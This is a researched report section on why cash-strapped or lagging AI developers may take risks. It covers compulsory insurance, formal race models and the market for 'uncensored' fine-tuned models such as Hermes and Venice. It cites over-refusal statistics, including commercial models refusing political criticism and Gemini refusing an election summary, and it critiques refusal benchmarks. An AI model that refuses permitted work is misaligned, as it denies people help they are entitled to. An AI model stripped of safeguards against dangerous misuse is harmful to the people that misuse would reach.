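Investors may also demand safeguards because they own shares in several AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, warns that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A fund with stakes in ten developers would bear more of that damage than any single developer would. Owning many companies can therefore make an investor more careful about accidents that would hurt them all, even if it also makes the investor less concerned about any one company failing.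 This helps prevent such accidents only if the investor takes the risk seriously and has enough influence over the developers.

### What happened when Texas made drillers buy insurance

Texas suddenly made oil drillers responsible for costs that they could previously escape by going bankrupt, which created a rare test of the judgment-proof problem. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study the effects of the change.

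Many of the drillers were tiny. Of the 8,235 that reported production between 1996 and early 2002, a fifth had annual revenue of about $26,600 or less, according to Boomhower. The owner of a well is supposed to plug it when production ends. If the owner disappears first, the state is left with an orphan well, which can leak into groundwater. Boomhower estimates that each orphan well causes about $120,000 in damage, though he warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. Even a fraction of that amount would bankrupt the smallest drillers.

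In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to insure against cleanup costs they couldn't pay themselves. The law, usually called a bond requirement, took effect in March 2002. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage (*Risky business*, American Economic Association, 2019). A careless driller with little money would therefore pay the most.

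Drillers had to meet the insurance requirement when they renewed their annual licences. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't choose when the rule started applying to them. This let Boomhower compare drillers that already had to insure with those that would have to a few months later. Among the smallest 80% of firms, the requirement reduced oil and gas production by about 5%.

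It also drove many of the smallest drillers out of business. The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the share of drillers that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of driller | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
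| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule had no clear effect on exits among the largest fifth of drillers. The drillers with the worst environmental records left, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of leases held by the smallest three fifths of drillers changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Large drillers transferred leases at almost the same rate as before.

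Environmental results improved too. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells fell by about 23%. Weighting each driller by its number of leases, Boomhower found that they fell by a third among the smallest 80% of drillers. Large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association. The rate at which departing firms left orphan wells fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80%. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards.

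Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. Boomhower couldn't match many of the blowouts to individual firms, so this figure covers the whole state and doesn't show whether small drillers were responsible for the improvement.

He also compared Texas with Louisiana to account for any industry-wide changes. Louisiana had no similar jump in exits. The comparison gave almost the same result for orphan wells but reduced the estimated fall in blowouts to 51%. The other rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural and are unlikely to explain the improvement.

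The timing leaves some doubt about how the law worked. Boomhower measured the fall in violations from June 2001, when Texas passed the law, nine months before the first drillers had to comply. Drillers may have improved their records in the hope of a lower premium, in which case the prospect of insurance accounted for part of the fall before any insurer was involved. The fall also reflects both better behaviour among the drillers that stayed and the departure of careless ones.

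The worst drillers left and far fewer wells became orphans, which is better evidence that small drillers had been avoiding their responsibilities than the exits alone. Exits wouldn't prove it, because any rule with a high fixed cost is harder on small firms. Lange and Redlinger (2018) found that smaller oil and gas operators cut production and left after new regulations, although the overall pace of drilling didn't change.

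The requirement achieved this without covering the full cost of cleanup. A company with 100 wells must post $250,000, or $2,500 a well, while plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. That shortfall gives companies an incentive to pass old wells to firms that can't pay for cleanup. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms, and that wells that changed hands were less likely to be plugged. Something similar could happen in AI if a large developer dropped a risky product and a start-up with few assets took it over.

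### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

A judgment-proof developer won't usually buy enough insurance by choice. If a developer with $5 million in assets insured itself against a $100 million harm, 95% of its premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell shows that a firm that cares only about its average profit would buy no cover unless the law required it.

If insurance were compulsory, the developer with $5 million in the earlier example would run the test. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the fair premium for a 2% chance of a $100 million harm is $2 million. The test would cost $300,000 and lower that premium to $1 million. The developer would also face the full expected cost of its business before deciding whether to release anything.

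Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see whether the developer has run the test properly. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and the insurance can make things worse. Without insurance, a developer with $40 million would have run the test because testing reduced its expected loss by $400,000. With full cover at a fixed premium, it would save nothing by testing. Shavell adds that paying the premium also leaves a firm with less to lose. He finds that when insurers can't observe how careful a firm is, requiring it to hold a minimum level of assets may be better.

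A minimum-asset rule shuts out firms without enough assets, regardless of how much harm they are likely to do. A company might be able to pay for the harm it would cause on average but not for the worst possible accident. Shavell therefore concludes that the best asset requirement is lower than the full harm. The best level of compulsory insurance can also be lower than the full harm, since some worthwhile firms couldn't afford the premium. The Texas requirement was well below the cost of cleanup and still had a large effect.

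The most detailed proposal for AI is modeled on nuclear power. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce lawsuits and keep different companies' insurers from paying for the same accident. Trout argues that the cap wouldn't make developers more careless if it were far above what they could pay themselves.

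He also expects compulsory insurance to correct overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for that distant risk now. Insurers could also inspect developers and fund safety research. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect power plants, and the customers who own one of the industry's mutual insurers must join a body that sets safety standards. That body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the utility's board and the government regulator its warnings, which had been ignored.

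Insurers don't always behave this way. In a later article on when insurance reduces harm, Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged firms to complete checklists instead of becoming safer. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, concludes that the market is unlikely to produce good catastrophe cover by itself. He proposes requiring only a few major developers to carry this cover, through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. He would also bar a developer from using its own insurance subsidiary, because the developer would still bear the risk.

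The strongest objection is that nobody can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Texas insurers could check a driller's past violations, and they covered familiar problems such as unplugged wells. An AI insurer would have no comparable record. The fair annual premium for a $100 billion harm would be $2 billion if the chance of it were 2% a year, but $10 million if the chance were 0.01%. If experts can't agree on which estimate is closer, an insurer might refuse cover, charge more than most developers could pay, or set a low price to win business.

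Trout answers that nuclear insurers faced the same lack of past accidents and priced the risk by studying how an accident could happen. That is a fair reply to the claim that insurance needs a long history of losses, but it assumes that inspectors can recognise a safe system. Engineers can check a reactor's valves and cooling pumps, whereas an AI insurer would have to rely on tests that may miss what a model can do. If the tests are poor, lower premiums will reward developers for passing them but won't make models much safer.

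Even a correctly priced policy has to come from an insurer that can pay. An insurer with $10 billion would treat a $100 billion accident as a $10 billion one, just as a judgment-proof developer would. Insurers can pool their resources, and Trout suggests that governments cover the risks insurers can't. But unless the government charges each developer according to its safety, the incentive to be careful disappears for losses above what private insurers cover.

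Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for accidents costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars than for the largest catastrophes. A cash-strapped developer's incentives also differ most from a rich one's for accidents of that size. Yet Trout's plan covers a few major developers, and a law that exempts small ones, as some AI statutes do, would leave out the companies with the least to lose. If the law included them, some start-ups would close, as the smallest Texas drillers did. In the earlier example, even the cheaper policy costs $1 million a year, a fifth of what the small developer owns.

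## Why a developer that is behind may take more risk

Limited liability and venture funding would encourage a developer to gamble even if it had no rivals. Competition adds another pressure, which economists and AI researchers have studied with formal models of races. The models differ on whether the firm in last place is the dangerous one. In several of them, the main effect of a firm catching up is that the leader becomes less careful.

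### The gap between the leader and its closest rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner builds its AI, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome.

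A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and describes capability, *c*, as how quickly a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. A cash-strapped developer would therefore start with a lower *c* than an equally talented rich one.

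Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To win, the second team has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning like this is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*

So the leader can stay in front only if it keeps its safety no higher than Δ/*e*. If the gap Δ is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

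With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the gap narrows to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. The second team loses in both cases, but its getting closer triples the risk. In this version of the model, a cash shortage that held the second team back would make the race safer.

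The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety of *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety of 0.8, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. This supports the idea that weak developers cut corners. But the more capable team still wins, so a weak team's low safety can cause a disaster only if its rivals are even weaker. AI developers are somewhere between the two cases, since they can test each other's released models but not their unreleased ones.

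### When a race does and doesn't erode safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that competition alone doesn't make companies careless. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't all compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers' reactions make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. These pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and an unsafe model would harm many people who hadn't bought it.

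A developer that is behind has reason to take more risk only if speed also brings a reward. The first company to develop a system may secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals, and win customers who later find it costly to switch. But a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues accept that coming second may be better, and describe their argument as an analysis of pessimistic cases in which being first is at least moderately valuable. Because copying is usually cheaper than inventing, a poor developer might gain the most from waiting, but it can wait only until its cash runs out.

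Where speed does pay, safety becomes a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each may do better by cutting corners. Take two companies. One of them earns *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it will be careful too when

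*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose a company with plenty of cash values the outcome at $10 million if it and its rival are both careful, $5 million if only the rival is careless, $9 million if only the company is careless, and $6 million if both are careless. It will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. A start-up faces the same payoffs, except that it would close if it were careful and a careless rival beat it to market, so that outcome is worth nothing to it. It needs to be at least 86% sure that its rival will be careful. The start-up may trust its rival and care about safety as much as the rich company does, but it can't survive being wrong about its rival. Askell and colleagues call this potential loss a company's exposure.

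They also note that cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it. A start-up that may close in six months has less time to do either.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes this tax in a race model in which firms have to buy their computing power. The model is useful for studying firms that are short of money, because a firm can afford less computing power when its price rises or when the firm's funding falls.

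Each firm divides its computing between performance (*K*) and safety (*L*). The results are

*p* = *B* · *K*ᵝ

*s* = *A* · *L*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

Here *p* is the system's performance, and *s* is the odds that the firm won't cause a disaster. An *s* of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are the firm's productivity at each kind of work, and α and β determine how fast the results improve with more computing. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times the computing to double its performance.

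The safety tax, θ, is about the percentage by which the safety term falls when performance rises by 1% and the firm spends no more on safety. If θ is zero, a better system is no harder to make safe. The tax could also be negative, for example if customers would buy only driverless cars that were both capable and safe.

The firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance, so a firm whose system performs twice as well as its only rival's wins two times out of three. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm a further amount, *d*. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause the disaster, including one that would have lost the race. If σ is the chance that nobody does, and *r* is the price of computing, a firm's expected payoff is

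σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*K* + *L*)

A one-percentage-point rise in σ is therefore worth 1% of *q* + *d* to a firm. Suppose the prize is $1 billion and a disaster costs the firms nothing beyond the lost prize. Making disaster one percentage point less likely is worth $9 million to a leader with a 90% chance of winning, but only $1 million to a follower with a 10% chance. If a disaster would also cost each of them $1 billion, the same improvement is worth $19 million to the leader and $11 million to the follower, a much smaller proportional gap. A judgment-proof developer has a *d* close to zero, so if it is also far behind, it gains very little from preventing a disaster.

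Jensen and colleagues then found that, when firms are identical, raising the price of computing for everyone makes a safe outcome more likely if, and only if, θ is greater than α/β. This follows from the formula for *s*. If a firm multiplies all its computing by some factor, its safety term is multiplied by that factor raised to the power α − θβ.

If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. When a firm halves its computing for both performance and safety, the effect depends on the safety tax, θ. If θ is 1.5, the safety term rises by about 19%, and a firm that started with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster would have a 91.5% chance. The weaker system is so much easier to make safe that half the safety computing makes it safer than before. If θ is 0.5, the safety term falls by about 16% and the same firm's chance drops to 88.3%, because the system is nearly as hard to make safe as before and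 the firm has only half the computing to do it with. The example fixes the split between performance and safety, but the threshold is the same in the full model, where firms can change the split.

Nobody knows the value of θ for today's systems. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022) in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which suggests a low tax. But a tendency to give harmless answers is only one kind of safety. The tax on preventing serious misuse may be much higher, because a model needs strong safeguards against misuse by hackers only once it can find flaws in software.

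### How helping a laggard can make everyone less safe

A funding shortage usually affects some developers more than others. Jensen and colleagues studied such differences by letting one firm pay less for computing than its rival, much as a start-up might after a cloud company invests in it.

Closing the gap can be harmful because better performance raises a firm's chance of winning more when the firms are evenly matched. If the leader's performance is 9 and the follower's is 1, the leader wins 90% of the time, and a 10% improvement raises its chance only to 90.8%. If both are at 5, the same improvement raises a firm's chance from 50% to 52.4%, a gain about three times as large. Funding that lets the follower catch up therefore gives both firms a stronger reason to move computing from safety to performance.

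When the safety tax is high, Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to subsidise the firm that is more productive at improving performance. This takes some competitive pressure off the leader, which can then be safer. In their example, the more productive firm gets twice as much performance from the same computing, and the subsidy halves the price that one firm pays. Subsidising the leader is safest when the tax is moderately high, but subsidising nobody is safest when it is very high.

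When the tax is low, subsidising the leader can backfire. Both firms would have invested in safety without the subsidy, but it widens the gap between them and pushes the follower to cut corners. In the main version of the model, the follower's mistakes can ruin everyone, and this case best fits the worry about poor developers. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the follower's shortcuts matter much less, and subsidising the leader is better for any θ above −1.

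A very large subsidy to one firm makes disaster extremely unlikely, whichever firm gets it, because the other can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can spend freely on safety, but a small subsidy can make disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues find that even subsidising the more careful firm often increases the danger if that firm is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival. The rival may respond to the tougher competition by cutting safety work, and the careful firm may be unable to make up for it.

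The claims rest on computer calculations for many chosen values of α, β, θ and the other parameters, and Jensen and colleagues say that these are not mathematical proofs. Firms in the model choose only once and can't enter or leave the market. This seriously limits its use for studying cash-strapped developers, whose main concern is whether they will still be in business next year.

### People in an experimental race

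Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online to play in pairs, each as a company. The game builds on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model Han co-wrote, in which safe development is slower and more expensive and a careless company endangers only itself.

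In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

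Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, choosing Unsafe in one more round earned an extra 1.4 units but cost a player who was certain to win about 11 units on average. A player who was certain to lose would keep the extra 1.4 units, because the risk applied only to winners.

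Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions, and none held up. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

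The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after seeing that the predictions had failed. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The opponent's last move had the strongest effect. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two players were roughly level, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the registered form of the analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

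The evidence on race position is much less convincing than the paper's title suggests. The table uses the published coefficients to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step a player was behind. Its two columns show the two full versions of the regression, only one of which accounts for the player's first move.

| Last round | Without first move | With first move |
|---|---|---|
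| Both chose Safe | +27% (*p* = 0.113) | +34% (*p* = 0.048) |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | +4% | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | −19% | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −22% | −19% |

Players who were behind were clearly more likely to choose Unsafe only after both players had chosen Safe, and that result was statistically significant in just one version. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind were less likely than others to choose it again. This may be because Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many people who prefer Unsafe.

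The experiment gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that losing makes them reckless. Even the evidence for copying comes from volunteers playing for a few pounds in a game where nobody else could get hurt. A company's managers have to consider investors, employees and lawyers, and they have more than a few minutes to decide.

### What the newest models add

In the models so far, firms choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

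If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader sometimes pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium. But a firm that is behind always races, even when the leader sometimes pauses. It adds no danger by doing so, because the risk depends only on the most capable system.

Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and the leader is two months of development beyond the safe level. The leader would have to pause for four months to let safety research catch up. A follower three months behind would catch up with the leader after three months of that pause. Both would then be only half a month of development beyond the safe level, and both might wait another month. If the follower catches up while they are still far beyond the safe level, both may race instead.

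A start-up that rushes to catch up may not be reckless, since the leader has already taken the risk of building something that capable. The danger is that once the start-up catches up, the leader has less reason to wait. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms race more readily when they care less about future profits. A developer that has to promise investors a 40% annual return, or that may close within months, would therefore be hard to rely on in a slowdown. The same is true of a firm that can hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

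In the model, both firms share safety research and can't speed it up or neglect it, so the results cover how fast firms go but not whether they skip their own tests.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. In his scenario, three equal laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that was jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

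Laboratories go too fast in this model because each wants to win the commercial prize and counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, not its rivals'. If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap in risk disappears. If he averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65%. These numbers depend partly on how he set the strength of the contest. He chose it so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so the contest accounts for whatever speed the other forces don't.

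He also finds that raising the share of computing every laboratory spends on safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, far less than the shared slowdown does. If this is even roughly right, a rich laboratory that rushes is a bigger problem than a poor one that underspends on safety, at least at the frontier.

Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly concludes that when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. A disaster then becomes more likely once one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking.

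More money for each firm wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk only when the number of firms is below a critical level and raise it above that level. Above the same level, firms race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. Rescuing a struggling developer could therefore increase the danger both by keeping another competitor in the race and by adding resources to a race that is already crowded.

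### Start-ups with no hope of winning

Most of these models describe firms that could plausibly come first. A start-up with a year of cash and a model well behind the best may have no such chance, so they may not apply to it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public version, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so a firm in tenth place could spend nothing on safety, or everything, without changing the result. Jensen and colleagues' contest instead gives weak firms too good a chance, since a firm with 1% of the leader's performance still wins about 1% of the time. Gan's model assumes that all laboratories are equal, so his result about adding another one doesn't cover a much weaker entrant.

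Older research on technology races, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, suggests that a firm far enough behind may become discouraged and stop trying. Such a firm would have no reason to rush, at least for the main prize. This would fit Madsen's findings on airlines.

But a start-up that can't win the main prize can still be in a race with firms like itself. Askell and colleagues' argument applies whenever second place is worth more than third, and so on down the ranking, not only when there is a single winner. Suppose five similar start-ups, all far behind the leading laboratories, are competing for one $50 million investment, and each has a 20% chance. If one of them moves computing from safety to performance and improves its model by 10%, its chance rises to 21.6% under Jensen and colleagues' contest formula, which is worth about $780,000 on average. If the other four do the same, each is back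 at 20% and all five models are less safe.

How dangerous such a race is depends on the safety tax. For example, a follower might have a tenth of the leader's performance and use a tenth as much computing on safety. If α is 0.5, θ is 1 and the leader has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the follower's chance is about 98%, because its weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is zero instead, the follower's chance is about 86%. The formula can't describe a firm that does no safety work, because it would put that firm's chance of disaster at 100%, however weak its model was.

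Start-ups that can't match the performance of the best models can still compete with each other by charging less, or by selling models that answer requests the leaders' models refuse.

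## Models sold as less restricted

Developers train most commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Harmful requests are hard to tell from harmless ones, so a cautious model also refuses some people who mean no harm. A small company that can't build the best model can instead sell one that refuses less. It can adapt a model that a larger company has already released and offer it to the customers its rivals turn away.

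If 100,000 people paid $10 a month for a less restricted model, it would bring in $1 million a month. That would raise the sales of the hypothetical developer with $2 million a month by half. For OpenAI, it would add $3 million to quarterly sales of about $10 billion, while a scandal over the product that reduced sales by 1% would cost $100 million a quarter. A large company therefore has good commercial reasons to leave these customers to a small one. The small company also saves whatever it would have spent on filters and monitoring.

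Fine-tuning, which means briefly training an existing model on chosen examples, needs little computing power and costs far less than building a model. The start-up Nous Research made the largest version of its Hermes 3 model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. According to *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024), the main training run took 2,086 chip-hours, or about 16 hours on 128 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $6,000. Staff, failed attempts and preparing the training examples cost extra, but a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer with only a few months of cash could afford to fine-tune a model.

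### Who wants fewer refusals

Some buyers are annoyed by refusals that protect nobody. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested 10 commercial models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) by asking them for material critical of governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests when the target was in a politically permissive country and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The requests came from Australia and most of the servers were in the United States, so the person asking was not in a country that punishes such criticism. Dataconomy's *Venice AI vs ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude* (2024) asked several chatbots to summarise the American presidential race, and Google's Gemini refused.

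Other buyers want role-play or sexual content. The developer Dolphin adapted a model from the French company Mistral for the chatbot service Venice, whose users can talk to invented characters. Dolphin trained its version on eight chips. *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* says the goal was the "most uncensored version" of Mistral's model, and that Venice made Dolphin's version the default for all its users.

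Adult content made with AI can earn a lot of money, but the model's developer may receive little of it. Fanvue, a subscription site, lets people sell images of performers who don't exist. In *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimates that the site reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, up from $40 million a year earlier. Fanvue's revenue shows demand for the content, but not how much its creators would pay for a less restricted model.

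Security researchers have a professional reason to want fewer refusals, because they test defences by imitating attackers. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, lists security tools and adversarial testing among the legitimate uses of Nous's models, but it is one developer's opinion and doesn't show how large this market is. Other users care most about privacy, and may accept a less restricted model as part of a service that doesn't store their conversations.

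### Nous Research and Hermes

Nous Research, founded in 2023, has made permissiveness part of its identity. It announced Hermes 3 in August 2024 as ["unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable"]. The "Hermes 3 Technical Report" contrasts the model with commercial ones that may refuse instructions on moral grounds, and states: "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime."

Hermes 3 was not clearly more capable than the model it came from. By Teknium and colleagues' own figures, its largest version beat Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 on nine of 17 tests and lost on the other eight. Its worst losses were on harder tests, with scores of 54.1 against 63.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 30.9 against 36.0 on difficult mathematics. A customer choosing between the two would have had more reason to pick Hermes for its behaviour than for its ability.

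Hermes 4 followed in August 2025 in three sizes. Nous built the two larger models, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters, from Llama 3.1, and the smallest, with 14 billion, from Alibaba's Qwen3. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the largest took 71,616 chip-hours on 192 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 16 days. Training all three took 88,934 chip-hours, which would cost about $356,000 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

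Nous had raised $50 million in April 2025, on top of about $20 million earlier, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*. The computing for Hermes 4 would have used less than 1% of the new money, so fear of running out of cash is an unlikely reason for the model's permissiveness, especially as Nous had already promoted Hermes 3 in the same way.

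Nous Research described its Hermes 4 models as ["unencumbered by censorship"] and "neutrally aligned" when it announced them. Tommy Shaughnessy, one of the company's investors, wrote that the caution of other models "is annoying as hell and hurts innovation and usability", VentureBeat reported.

### What RefusalBench measures

To support these claims, Nous built its own test, RefusalBench. Its staff listed 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was a refusal. In most categories a model scores by answering, so a higher score means fewer refusals. Nous reversed the scoring for three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm.

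On RefusalBench, the largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, and 43.2 without it. GPT-4o scored 17.67, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17 and GPT-5 scored 11.34. Hermes 4 answered more requests than any of those rivals did, although 57.1% isn't exactly the share it answered, because of the three reversed categories. VentureBeat described RefusalBench as a measure of how often AI systems refuse, which could mislead readers into thinking that Hermes 4 refused 57% of requests.

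Nous chose categories that leading models usually refuse, so those models were bound to score badly. The scores show how they respond to sensitive requests but don't measure how often they refuse ordinary ones. The judge also checked only for refusals, so a wrong answer could score as well as a right one.

A model with a high score can even be less capable. The table compares the three sizes of Hermes 4 in reasoning mode, using results from Teknium and colleagues.

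| Size of Hermes 4 | RefusalBench | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 74.3 | 60.2 | 42.5 | 5.5 |
| 70 billion | 59.5 | 66.1 | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| 405 billion | 57.1 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 25.8 |

The smallest model refused the fewest requests but also had the least knowledge. Its low refusal rate is partly due to its different base model, Qwen3, which scored 42.2 at that size before Nous adapted it. Despite its lower score, the largest Hermes 4 could be more dangerous than the smallest if misused, because it is more likely to give correct help when it does answer.

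Low refusal rates are not unique to small companies. Grok 4, from the well-funded xAI, scored 51.3 on RefusalBench, closer to Hermes 4 than to GPT-4o. Nous Research kept using the test to promote its models. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* again claimed the best RefusalBench result among popular models, this time for a model built on an open one from ByteDance.

### Venice and its 2.2% refusal rate

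Venice sells access to more than 200 models through one website and app, and removes many of the content filters that competing services use. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees founded the company in 2024 with Jesse Proudman. Venice keeps conversations on the user's device instead of on its own servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

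Its best-known model is Venice Uncensored, which Dolphin adapted from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. In its announcement *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers the model, advertised a refusal rate of 2.2%, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The 2.2% figure comes from the seller. Ludditus' *Venice, Wyoming*, a personal blog, quotes the same figure from Venice's model selection menu.

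OpenRouter's announcement doesn't list the requests, how many there were or who judged the answers. It also doesn't identify which of Anthropic's Claude models refused 71% of the requests. Refusal rates depend heavily on which requests are chosen. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.76 on RefusalBench, which means it refused roughly 83% of those prompts, compared with 64% in OpenRouter's announcement. Neither number is wrong, but a buyer can't compare Venice's 2.2% with a result from any other test.

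### Needless refusals and useful ones

Even an accurate refusal rate leaves out what the model refused. Suppose three models each receive 50 harmless requests and 50 dangerous ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Refusal rate | Difference between the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50% | 100 points |
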